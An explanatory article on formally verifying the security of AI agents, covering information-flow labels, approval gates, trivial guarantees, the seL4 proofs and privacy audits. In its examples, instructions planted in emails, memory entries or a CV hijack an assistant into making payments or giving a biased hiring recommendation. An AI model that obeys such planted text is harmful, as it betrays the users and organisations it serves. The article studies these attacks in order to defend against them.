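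To apply the formal model to a deployed agent, Moon and Varshney assume *effect exclusivity*, which means that every outside effect the agent can cause passes through the verified interface and appears in the model as an event. The office assistant whose calendar invitations skipped the checker would violate this assumption. So would an agent that could open network connections directly or exploit a fault in the operating system. As an example of such a fault, Moon and Varshney cite a Linux flaw disclosed in April 2026 that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. They recommend running the verified layer inside a separate sandbox that confines the whole program.

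The researchers applied the method to PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines for building agents. In the proof, the framework's interface has four kinds of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside a designated folder, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny checked the proof and translated the verified program into Python. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first such proof for an agent framework.

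Moon and Varshney used language models to write the specifications and proofs, with tests to catch specifications that hold trivially. They ran the process four times in total on two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through a workflow. This is good evidence that the method works on a small framework, but they acknowledge that it still has to be tested on a commercial one with dozens of actions. They also didn't measure how many tasks an agent can complete behind the verified layer.

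The guarantee is also only as specific as the actions the interface permits. If one of those actions is "run any command", the proof covers the request to run a command but not what the command does. Companies like to give agents such general actions because they are useful, so there may well be little demand for an agent with the strongest guarantee.

### PerMIT and the length of the trusted list

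Moon and Varshney list what a user still has to trust, known as the trusted computing base: the policy, the relations that connect the two models, effect exclusivity, the small piece of code that turns the AI model's text into actions, and Dafny. The list can grow much longer when an agent does more.

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, prove theorems about agents with long-term memory, where an instruction planted in one email may stay in the assistant's notes for weeks before it takes effect. PerMIT gives the planning language model only trusted text and replaces everything else with *handles*, names that the model can pass around without seeing the contents. The contents become available only if somebody confirms them at a gate, which displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. The agent can then revise its plan using what it has learned. A plan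 fixed in advance can't adapt this way, and Jiang and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing tasks that reported zero task success for CaMeL.

They prove two theorems about a single user's agent:

- **Action integrity:** every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value that the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool.
- **Reasoning integrity:** take two runs with the same user input and the same random choices, but different untrusted content. If the gate displayed the same things and received the same decisions in both, the planning language model did the same things in both.

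The second theorem is noninterference with one exception, the gate. Lean has checked the core of both proofs. For them to protect Alice, however, all of the following must be true:

- The software captures everything that arrives from outside and labels it by its source.
- Nothing can alter an item in memory once the software has stored it.
- The gate displays exactly the value that it will release.
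- Somebody has correctly decided which tools are sensitive, because the agent may send text of its own to the others.
- The isolated language model that searches the untrusted memory has no tools.
- Whoever makes the decision at the gate is right to accept.
- The running software matches the version described in Lean.

This list covers only a single user. PerMIT also lets users share memories, and an item becomes generally trusted once enough people have confirmed it. The guarantees for sharing need further assumptions about how accurate those people are and how many false identities an attacker can create. The main paper ends on page 11. The full formal development, which includes a separate ledger of assumptions, begins on page 35, and its last chapter starts on page 144.

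A product with a shorter list may simply have left its assumptions unstated, so the length of this list is not a reason to prefer that product. Alice's employer can check most of these conditions one by one. The decision at the gate is the hardest to check. Microsoft warns that asking people to approve every important action scales poorly and makes them less vigilant. PerMIT also lets a language model make the decision, and Jiang and colleagues observed no successful attacks when they tested this on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of memory attacks. But this puts an AI model back inside the trusted computing base, so the assurance for that part of the system comes from a test.

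PerMIT ties a confirmation to an exact value and a tool, but not to a purpose, a time or the other values in the same request. Suppose Alice confirms account A and £50 for one payment, and account B and £5,000 for another. A later payment of £5,000 to account A would satisfy action integrity, because she has confirmed both values for the payment tool. The theorem would therefore hold even though Alice never approved that payment.

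### Whether deterministic enforcement is enough

In February 2026, some researchers made the stronger claim that deterministic enforcement is necessary and sufficient for authorization, the decision whether an agent may take a particular action. Enforcement is deterministic if the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer.

The case that AI agents need fixed security rules is fairly good. If a filter misses one attack in a thousand, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends a thousand emails has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A fixed rule that covers the attack stops all thousand. But a check that can fail is acceptable if its failure rate is low enough, so fixed rules aren't strictly necessary. An attacker could in principle guess the secret key behind a digital signature, yet banks rely on signatures to authorize payments because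 the chance is negligible even after billions of attempts. An authorization check needs a failure rate of that sort, and filters built on language models come with no such bound.

Sufficiency is harder to defend, because System Z is deterministic and yet grants every request. A more charitable reading assumes that the policy is right, the labels are correct and effect exclusivity holds. The claim is then nearly true by definition, because software that checks every action against the right policy will allow only authorized actions. But a buyer would mostly want to know whether those three assumptions hold.

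*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents, found through a search of six databases in May 2026. It grades the evidence with GRADE, a system from medical research for rating how certain a body of evidence is. Seven of the field's nine principal claims received the lowest rating, "Very Low". Each rests on one or two studies in a narrow area, and further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

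However, the ratings apply to measured results of the kind that buyers use to decide whether a proved system is worth having. A mathematical proof doesn't become doubtful because only one group has published it. On one benchmark in the survey, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. If that holds more widely, a language model that writes both the policy and the proof will often prove the wrong thing. The survey also includes a single study of household agents, in which monitoring an agent as it runs reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%, a figure more precise than one study can support.

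The most direct evidence on sufficiency comes from a study of agents that carry out transactions. Software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they turned to other unsafe actions. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and say that other researchers need to replicate it. They also conclude that no existing system gives a formal guarantee for a task as a whole. The theorems about Fides, LLMbda, PocketFlow and PerMIT are consistent with that conclusion, since they guarantee limits on actions and information flows but don't guarantee that the agent will complete its task.

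## Guarantees that hold trivially

An agent that never did anything would satisfy the theorems about Fides, LLMbda, PocketFlow and PerMIT, because these theorems only limit what an agent may do or reveal. This is one form of *trivial satisfaction*, in which a system meets a formal property without giving people the protection or usefulness they wanted. A property can also be too weak, so that harmful behaviour satisfies it, as System Z satisfied Bell and LaPadula's definition. Or it can be *vacuously true*, restricting only events that never happen in the formal model. A proof checker accepts the theorem in all three cases because it is true.

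### How labels spread

Weak security properties for AI agents often start from the reasonable complaint that labels spread too widely. In Fides, the language model's answers inherit every label in its input, which Costa and colleagues call sound but possibly too conservative. More precise labels are hard to justify because any word in the input may slightly influence any word in the output.

The labels in *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) combine in the same way as those in Fides, so reading another item can remove permitted readers or lower the trust level, but never restore either. With five possible readers and two levels of trust, the label can tighten at most six times. After that, nobody may read what the assistant writes, and it may not take any action that requires trusted data. If the labels stop the office assistant from replying to Bob, reading more data can't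 lift the restriction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result label explosion, where every piece of data ends up with every label, which defeats the purpose of tracking them.

Better design can delay this. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents, varying their number, types and connections. Some choices reduced the loss of useful work, but design alone couldn't fully prevent it. They conclude that agents also need ways to declassify data.

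### Exceptions that remove the protection

A developer whose assistant keeps refusing to answer suppliers might respond by endorsing every incoming email, which means relabelling it as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) includes a tiny program that endorses the text "x", which was labelled untrusted. A check that would have rejected the text now accepts it, even though only the label has changed.

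If the assistant endorses every email, none of its data counts as untrusted, so it always satisfies the policy that nothing untrusted may influence a consequential action. The planted instruction in Bob's email can then determine who receives a payment. A rule that declassifies every summary would similarly let a summary reveal the merger plan. LLMbda's endorsement command has no effect if untrusted data influenced the decision to run it. This limits what an attacker can do with the command, but a developer can still write a blanket endorsement into the trusted part of the program without invalidating the proofs.

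Narrower exceptions keep more of the protection. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let a user endorse particular pieces of untrusted data. For secrets, they prefer to ask the user about each tool call, because whether releasing private information is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

APPA also limits each permission to a single call. When its software blocks an action, it reports which permitted steps could clear the block. One is to get a ruling from a person or program with authority over that kind of action. The ruling covers the exact call, including its recipient and contents, and leaves the conversation's label unchanged, so the agent can't reuse the permission. Another is to clean the data with an approved program, such as one that removes personal details.

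An agent can also read untrusted material in a *child branch*, a temporary copy of the conversation that starts with the same label. Before the branch opens, the main agent sets the format of the answer. To help the main agent judge how urgent a public bug report is, for example, the branch might return a ticket number and one of four severity levels. The software then discards the rest of the branch, including any planted instructions it read. An attacker who controls the branch can still make it return the wrong severity. Kravchenko and colleagues treat the decision to trust that answer as part of the trusted computing base, along with the cleaning programs.

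With three language models, APPA completed 176, 179 and 180 of 200 attempts on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step office tasks, and no attack succeeded. With one of the models, completion fell to 35% without the suggested remedies and to 56.5% without child branches, so most of the usefulness came from the ways to recover from a block. These results are encouraging, although Bench-Corp concentrates on the situations APPA was designed for. A company could still register a cleaning program that approves everything, and Kravchenko and colleagues warn that such mistakes can create false assurance.

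### Measuring influence in bits

In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the spread of labels by measuring how much each part of the input influences the output. Their method, Geometric Information Flow, slightly changes the numbers that represent a passage inside the language model and estimates how much this shifts the next-word probabilities. A small shift means the passage has little influence.

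The method approximates the language model by a noisy linear channel, Y = AU + N. Here U is the small change to the passage, A describes how strongly the output responds, and N is random noise. The output then reveals the following amount about the change:

½ log det(I + τAAᵀ),

where τ is the variance of the change. If A is a single number a, this is ½ log₂(1 + τa²) bits. With τ = 1, a response of a = 1 gives half a bit and a = 10 gives about 3.3 bits.

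In the paper's example, a hiring assistant must reject anyone with less than five years of experience. A CV from someone with two years contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant follows it. The hidden instruction has an estimated influence of 82 bits on the recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's criteria and 16 for the remaining text. The software can therefore single out the hidden instruction instead of treating the whole conversation as untrusted. On three benchmarks, the method flagged nearly all the harmful flows.

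A proof checked in Lean shows that the estimate doesn't undercount the true influence of sufficiently small changes, under certain assumptions about smoothness. Štorek and colleagues stress that this certifies the mathematics and not any deployed AI model. An instruction can also have a large effect but little measured influence. If a planted instruction raises the probability that the model writes a particular account number to 99.99%, slightly altering the instruction hardly changes that probability, so the measured influence is close to zero even though the instruction determined which account gets paid. The benchmark results suggest that this is uncommon, but the theorem doesn't exclude it. Whoever deploys the method must also choose how many bits of influence to tolerate, and a single bit is enough to reveal whether a merger is going ahead.

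### A rule about an empty list

"A manager approved every email that the assistant sent to an outsider" is true if the assistant has never sent one. Such a rule can pass a proof checker without restricting anything. The risk is greater when language models write the specification, because a specification that requires nothing may be the easiest to prove.

Moon and Varshney anticipated part of this problem when they used language models to verify PocketFlow. The model that wrote the safety property saw the interface and a trusted template, but not the code, so it couldn't simply redescribe what the code already did. They called this separation an information barrier. Each specification then had to pass three gates before the final proof attempt:

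- **Resolution:** Dafny must be able to read the specification and check its types within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity:** The software empties the supporting proofs and removes almost everything from the *inductive invariant*, the condition that every step must preserve. Verification must now fail. If it still succeeds, the specification didn't require the structure that the proof was meant to establish.
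- **Discrimination:** A language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file. Verification must again fail, since otherwise the specification can't distinguish a faithful description from a faulty one.

One specification passed all three gates, and Dafny accepted its final proof, although one of its safety rules was vacuously true. The fault appeared in a document-retrieval workflow because the template had no field for the workflow's data. In simplified terms, suppose the template has a list of files the agent has read and a rule that every file on the list must come from a permitted folder. With the barrier in place, the language model recorded the workflow's activity in this list, the closest available field, so the rule still restricted something. In a comparison without the barrier, the language model saw the code, identified the mismatch and never wrote to the list. The list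 was therefore empty in every reachable state, and the rule held whatever the agent retrieved.

The gates missed the empty rule because they test the part of the proof that maintains the invariant, and the rule was one of the safety conclusions drawn from the invariant. Moon and Varshney say a further check is needed to confirm that each safety conclusion applies to something that can occur. Their experiment was small, and the fault appeared only when they removed the barrier. It doesn't show how often the problem arises, but it does show that a proof can pass these gates even when one of its safety rules is empty. The containment theorem was unaffected because it holds for any policy.

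### Secure because useless

An office assistant that answers every request with a refusal never leaks the merger plan. Real agents can come closer to this than their security scores suggest. On AgentThreatBench, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Kravchenko and colleagues compared APPA with setups they had built from Microsoft's published description of Fides. Under ordinary instructions, one language model suffered no successful attacks with either APPA or the most protective Fides setup. It achieved 69.2% of its goals with APPA and 26.7% with Fides. A buyer who saw only the number of attacks couldn't tell the two apart. (The comparison applies to these particular setups, and better policies might have improved the Fides result.)

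Image classifiers provide an even purer example. A classifier f is *ε-robust* at an image x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x.

Robustness guarantees are meant to stop attackers from changing a program's answer by altering an image too slightly for people to notice. A program that calls every picture a cat is ε-robust everywhere, for every ε. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to calculate a guaranteed radius, which is to divide the gap between the two highest scores by √2 × L, where L limits how fast the scores can change as the image changes. The cat program's scores never change, so L can be arbitrarily close to zero and the radius arbitrarily large.

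Brau and colleagues point out that such a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. They therefore use *robust accuracy*, the probability that a prediction is both correct and ε-robust. If there are ten equally common kinds of picture, the cat program's robust accuracy is only 10%. This measure is less informative when one answer is much more common than the others. If 99% of medical scans are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" has a robust accuracy of 99% but misses every sick patient.

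A poorly chosen measure can even score a useless program above a useful one. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, studied classifiers that add random noise to an image many times and take the most common answer. More consistent answers give a larger certified radius. Researchers often compared these classifiers by average radius, counting wrong answers as zero. Sun and colleagues proved that a constant classifier can exceed any chosen average if it uses enough noisy copies.

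In one example, two kinds of image are equally common. One program always gives the same answer, so it is wrong half the time. The other gives the right answer on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, so a majority vote over its answers on those copies is nearly always right.

| Noisy copies per image | Average radius, constant program | Average radius, useful program |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
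| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 copies, the constant program always scores higher. This matters in practice because, of ten methods from major conferences that used customized classifiers and claimed the best results so far, seven based the claim solely on average radius. Sun and colleagues found that the leading training methods had raised this average by doing better on easy images and worse on hard ones.

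### Classifiers that ignore meaningful changes

A classifier can also be useful on ordinary images and still fail to respond to changes that should affect its output. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test images, even if an attacker changed the brightness of every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

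That limit is large enough to turn a 3 into what people read as a 5. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 images automatically and 50 by hand, always within the limit, and asked people to read the results. On the automatic set, the classifier kept the original answer 96% of the time, as its makers had intended, but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade set, it agreed with them 12% of the time. They accepted that the proof was mathematically correct. The mistake was to assume that a change within the limit never changes the digit.

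A smaller limit helps, but pixel brightness is a poor measure of what a picture means. A better measure of distance would put any two pictures of a 3 closer together than a picture of a 3 and a picture of anything else. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as recognizing digits perfectly. Anyone who had one could keep one labelled example of each digit and give each new picture the label of the nearest example, and that label would always be right. A complete formal definition of "a change that doesn't matter" would therefore solve the problem the classifier was built for.

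Later work has reduced the conflict without removing it. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found that training a small network to resist slight changes reduced its accuracy from 80.0% to 57.9% on images altered to show a different digit. When they trained a network on both kinds of image at once, it reached 79% accuracy on slightly changed images and 71% on those with a new digit. They used only 100 test images of each kind.

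In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found the same mistake in a standard test on small colour photographs. The test allows much smaller changes, at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, but they estimated from a small study that about 10% of the altered images no longer fit their original labels. To get a perfect score, a classifier would have to disagree with people about those images.

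*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) certifies predictions against changes described in words, such as a different colour, texture or background. These changes are closer to what users care about, but there is no standard way to measure them. The evaluation therefore relies partly on people checking whether the altered images show the intended change.

### Tests for triviality

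Engineers can check whether a guarantee holds trivially before relying on its proof. The table applies five tests to three trivial versions of the office assistant: one that endorses every email, one whose safety rule concerns a list that is always empty, and one whose checker blocks everything.

| Test | Endorses every email | Empty list | Blocks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the restricted event can happen | misses | catches | catches |
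| Change the specification | misses | catches | catches |
| Try an unsafe version of the system | catches | catches | misses |
| Write an independent definition | may catch | may catch | may catch |
| Require usefulness | misses | misses | catches |

Engineers who have proved a rule about outgoing email can also check reachability by asking for an example run in which the assistant sends an email. Moon and Varshney propose a check of this kind. It would have caught the empty list but not System Z, which could have supplied any number of examples. An example shows only that the event can happen, and it may exist only in the formal model, for instance if the deployed product has email switched off.

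Engineers can check whether a guarantee holds trivially by changing the specification and rerunning the proof. If they replace "every recipient is inside the organization" with "every recipient is outside" and the proof still succeeds, the assistant isn't sending anything. The vacuity and discrimination gates didn't test the safety rule this way, because they changed only the proof file. The method also can't reveal that a rule is missing.

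Engineers can check for a trivial guarantee by making the system unsafe on purpose, for example by letting it obey instructions in emails, and confirming that the proof then fails. System Z was an early test of this kind, and Bell and LaPadula's definition of security failed it by counting the unsafe system as secure. The method only covers unsafe versions that somebody has thought of.

Experiments need the same precaution. Kravchenko and colleagues ran Bench-Corp with permissive versions of the defences and found that 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded, so the zero success rate against APPA wasn't due to weak attacks. They left out AgentDojo because current leading language models resist its attacks without any defence, so a zero there would be little evidence about the labels.

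Two teams can write the requirement separately and compare their definitions. Moon and Varshney's barrier is a limited version of this, since it stops the writer of the property from copying the code. Disagreement between the teams is informative, but agreement is weaker evidence because both may have worked from a policy document that omitted calendar invitations.

**Usefulness.** The theorem can cover some of a system's usefulness. Good's mail filter had to send any message labelled no higher than "secret", whereas the office assistant's requirement only permits sending. Requiring the checker to send permitted emails would rule out one that blocks everything, and engineers could prove that the checker meets this requirement. They couldn't prove that the language model will ever draft an email, because the proof allows it to output anything, so they have to measure that on realistic tasks.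 Those measurements won't expose a blanket endorsement, because it usually improves the score.

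## From a proved design to running code and a certificate

Suppose the office assistant's engineers have correctly proved that the design of their checking program has a nontrivial security property. The company still has to compile the checker and run it on an operating system and a chip. For most products, the only evidence that all of this matches the design (premise 3) is testing and careful reading. A few teams have proved the match instead. The most thorough example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers completed their first proof about its code in July 2009.

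### The seL4 proof chain

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. A fault in the kernel can undo the protection in every program that runs on it, including a proved email checker. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, applies a rule of thumb of one to three faults per thousand lines and concludes that these systems contain thousands of faults.

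seL4 is a *microkernel*, which means that the kernel contains only the functions that cannot run anywhere else. It has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. File systems, network software and device drivers run above it as ordinary programs, and the kernel keeps them apart. The proof about it has three links:

1. A formal *specification* describes everything the kernel may do. The developers proved that a kernel which follows it enforces integrity (no program changes data without permission), confidentiality (no program learns another's data without permission) and availability (no program takes away another's resources).
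2. The developers proved that the C code refines the specification, so it does only what the specification allows.
3. Automatic tools prove that the machine code behaves as the C code does.

The third link exists because the compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and because the rules of C are ambiguous enough that the compiler may give a program a different meaning from the one the proof assumes. The tools check the machine code the compiler produced for this one kernel instead of trying to prove the compiler correct.

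The proofs for the first two links use Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every proof step with a small trusted core. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says that the proof's assumptions are much more likely to cause problems than the proof itself.

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in another paper titled *seL4*, estimate that the second link took around 25 person-years. Heiser gives a figure of 11 person-years, excluding the investment in reusable tools, and reports 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. He also says that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification would roughly quadruple the work.

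### The 2013 proof about secrets

Murray and colleagues proved the confidentiality part, a variant of noninterference, for the kernel's C code, which by then had 8,830 lines. They divided the machine into *partitions*, compartments with their own programs and memory, and a policy stated which partitions may send information to which. They assumed that all programs running after setup are malicious, work together, and were written with knowledge of the kernel's code and the whole configuration.

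They estimated that proving it directly about the C code would have taken more than 25 person-years, so they worked on the specification and relied on the second link to extend the result to the code. Ordinary refinement can lose secrecy, so they chose a version of noninterference that allows no arbitrary choice visible to a user. Finding and settling every such choice in the specification took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. The security proof itself took 26, and a new scheduler that gives each partition a fixed turn took the remaining two.

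The proof attempt exposed leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. A program in seL4 uses an object, such as a block of memory, through a *capability*, which combines a reference to the object with a set of rights. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears. If two partitions hold capabilities to the same object and one deletes its own, the kernel's behaviour depends on whether the other still has a copy, so the first partition may learn something about the second. To prevent this, whoever configures the machine must put a spare copy of every such capability where no partition can reach it, so that the last copy never disappears. As a result, nobody can later remove a communication channel between partitions.

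They handled interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond, in the same way. The kernel doesn't isolate one partition's interrupts from another's, so the theorem requires all interrupts except the timer's to be disabled, and drivers have to poll their devices instead.

Apart from the scheduler and one minor edit, the project changed no C code. Murray and colleagues remark that the proof therefore made seL4 no more secure, but provided very strong evidence about how secure it was. A certifier needs that evidence from a proof, but it applies only when the kernel is configured as the proof assumes. If a customer leaves the other interrupts on, the theorem no longer covers their system.

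### Covert and timing channels

Covert channels, the unintended signalling routes that Bell and LaPadula's formal model left out, come in two kinds. In a *storage channel*, the sender changes something that the receiver can read, such as a processor register that the kernel did not clear. In a *timing channel*, as Nair explains in *Updating L4v Invariants to Aid Time Protection Proofs*, the receiver gets information from how long something takes or when it happens. Two programs that share a processor's cache, its small fast memory, can communicate this way. If Alice's program fills the cache, it pushes out the data that Bob's program had stored there, and the next reads by Bob's program run slower.

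The 2013 proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels, because the formal model of the hardware has no clock beyond the ticks of the scheduler. Murray and colleagues knew of one in their own design. The kernel doesn't respond to the timer while it is serving a program's request, so a partition can make a request just before its turn ends and start the next partition's turn late. Suppose two partitions alternate in turns of 10 milliseconds, and the second can tell "late" from "on time". The first can then send one bit every 20 milliseconds, or 50 bits a second. A merger memo of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 320 seconds. (The figures for the turns are invented.)

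Designers can shrink this channel by refusing requests near the end of a turn, and can reduce others by clearing or dividing the cache. Each remedy slows the machine, and the right balance between speed and security depends on where the customer will use it. But Sison (2026) reports that researchers who tested Intel-compatible and Arm processors found no instruction to clear many of the parts that programs share within a core. In some cases they couldn't switch the feature off either, which left timing channels that no operating system could close. Work on proofs about time is continuing, but chip makers will have to provide some of the necessary hardware mechanisms.

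### Assumptions that failed

Besides timing, the seL4 Foundation lists the following among the things its proofs take for granted:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code, which enter and leave the kernel and manage the cache, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
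- No device misuses *direct memory access*, by which hardware such as a network card writes to memory without going through the processor.

Developers reviewed the assembly and start-up code thoroughly by hand. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that more than 15 years of tests and use have revealed no functional correctness defects since 2009 in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code, but have revealed small defects in every class of unverified code. The project is reporting on its own product, but it also publishes damaging news, which is consistent with the claim.

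The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a fault that let a program crash the machine by asking the kernel to perform cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use at the given address. The fault was in every previous version for 32-bit Arm processors, including configurations with complete proofs, and the developers rated it critical. Four months earlier, Heiser had written that verification rules out kernel crashes if the proof's assumptions hold, and one of those assumptions was that cache maintenance is correct.

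The same release fixed a leak in which the kernel failed to switch one processor register properly between programs in certain Arm configurations, again including verified ones. In 2013, Murray and colleagues had described almost the same failure as something their proof might miss, giving the example of a kernel that is moved to a new chip and does not clear some of its registers. Someone who had used the list of assumptions to decide where to look for faults might have found this one sooner.

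Before the following release, version 17.0.0, the developers audited code that the proofs don't cover, and the AI company Anthropic reported a number of the issues, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

What the developers have proved also varies by machine. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements.

| Configuration | Code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality |
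|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, i.MX8M Mini board | yes | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time extensions | yes | no | no |
| 64-bit Intel-compatible | yes | no | no |

All of these are for a single processor core, but nearly every server and laptop has several. A supplier who runs seL4 on an ordinary Intel server can truthfully call the kernel "formally verified", yet nobody has proved that this version keeps data confidential. June Andronick, who helped lead the verification, warns in her talk *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that "verified" doesn't mean zero bugs. Some suppliers call a program "verified" when they have proved only that it never divides by zero.

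### Where the bugs are in verified software

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that other researchers had proved correct. Each system coordinates data across several computers, which is hard to get right. By reading and testing the code, the team found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

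Eleven of the bugs were in the code connecting the proved part to the network, the disk or the users. In Verdi, a client could insert extra commands into a request because this code packed messages carelessly. In Chapar, a duplicated network packet could leave the data inconsistent, much as a repeated message had defeated the Wi-Fi handshake. Three more bugs were in specifications and two were in the verification tools, one of which could make the tools accept an incorrect program. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. They then built a toolkit to test the boundaries between the proved and unproved parts, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

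CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, has a similar record. The seL4 Foundation quotes a study that used about six years of processor time to test compilers with randomly generated programs. The study found bugs in every compiler's middle stage, the part that optimizes code, except CompCert's.

A harder test is to hire a red team, people paid to break in. The US defence research agency DARPA's programme High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) rebuilt the software of drones and other vehicles with verified components, including seL4. One vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Hartnett (2016), in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed*, reports that the programme's red team could have taken over the original helicopter easily. In the summer of 2015 the team tried again, with six weeks and access to one part of the onboard computer,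 but failed to break out of that part or disrupt the flight controls.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a further trial in February 2017, with the helicopter in the air. The attacks came from rogue camera software and an infected USB stick inserted during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter continued to fly safely. In 2021, DARPA let visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference attack an seL4-based drone, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

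These trials are good evidence for the architecture as a whole, but they can't separate the effect of the proofs from that of the redesign. Engineers had split the helicopter's software into isolated parts, which would have hindered an attacker even on an unproved microkernel. Six weeks is also a short test, since some flaws go undiscovered for years. The cache fault in seL4 was presumably present throughout the trials.

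The bug study and the helicopter trials are compatible, because the proved part held up in both. Fonseca and colleagues examined the code around it and found many bugs, while the HACMS engineers designed the helicopter so that much of the surrounding code could fail without bringing the aircraft down. In the office assistant, the equivalent of the connecting code is the small parser that turns a language model's text into a request to send an email. The parser is part of the trusted computing base of the verified agent framework PocketFlow, and an auditor with a limited budget should probably start with it.

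### A privacy guarantee that the code did not keep

Machine learning has a well-known case of the same failure. *Differential privacy* limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's record. A training method M has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

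A small ε means that including the record hardly changes the output. Developers keep ε small by limiting each record's influence on training and adding random noise.

In 2022, a group published code for a training method with a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 0.00001. Since e^0.21 is about 1.23, one record should have raised the probability of any result by at most about 23%. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested the claim in *Debugging Differential Privacy*. They trained thousands of small networks on images of handwritten digits, some with one chosen image in the data and some without it. They then tried to tell from each finished network whether its training data had included that image.

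If a test flags 5% of the networks that saw the image, an ε of 0.21 requires it to flag at least about 4% of those that didn't. The auditors found a far larger difference. They concluded that ε was at least 2.79, which allows the two rates to differ by a factor of about 16, and they were 99.99999999% confident that the claimed guarantee was false. The code had added less noise than the theorem assumed, so a reader who checked only the theorem would not have noticed the error.

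Auditing has since come to require less computation. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, avoided training thousands of networks by independently inserting or omitting many records in a single run. Later auditors also found a problem much more widespread than one faulty program. The usual proof for private training assumes that the software draws each batch of data at random. Many developers instead shuffle the data and work through it in order, which is faster, but still report the privacy figure from the proof. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or Not to Shuffle*, showed that developers had overstated the privacy of models trained this way by up to four times, and by up to ten with two common variations on shuffling.

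An audit of this kind can refute a guarantee but can't establish one, since a cleverer test might reveal more. A buyer should still want an audit alongside a proof, because the auditor runs the real code and doesn't have to trust anyone's account of what it does.

### What certificates have covered

The Orange Book sorted computer systems into seven classes, from D at the bottom to A1 at the top. A1 required a chain similar to seL4's, but without the lower part. Developers had to supply a formal model of the security policy, with a proof that it was consistent, and a formal top-level specification of the design. They then had to show that the specification conformed to the model, by formal proof where tools allowed it and by informal argument elsewhere. The last step was an informal comparison of the specification with the source code. The Orange Book treated proof down to the source code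 as a goal for a future class beyond A1.

So an A1 certificate was strongest in the middle, between policy and code. Somebody still had to accept that the formal model captured the policy, which System Z had called into question, and somebody had to read the code and agree that it matched the design. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, adds that the seven classes were explicitly for standalone computers, at a time when offices were connecting theirs. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, records that government and industry invested heavily in these evaluations and then largely abandoned both the criteria and the security model behind them.

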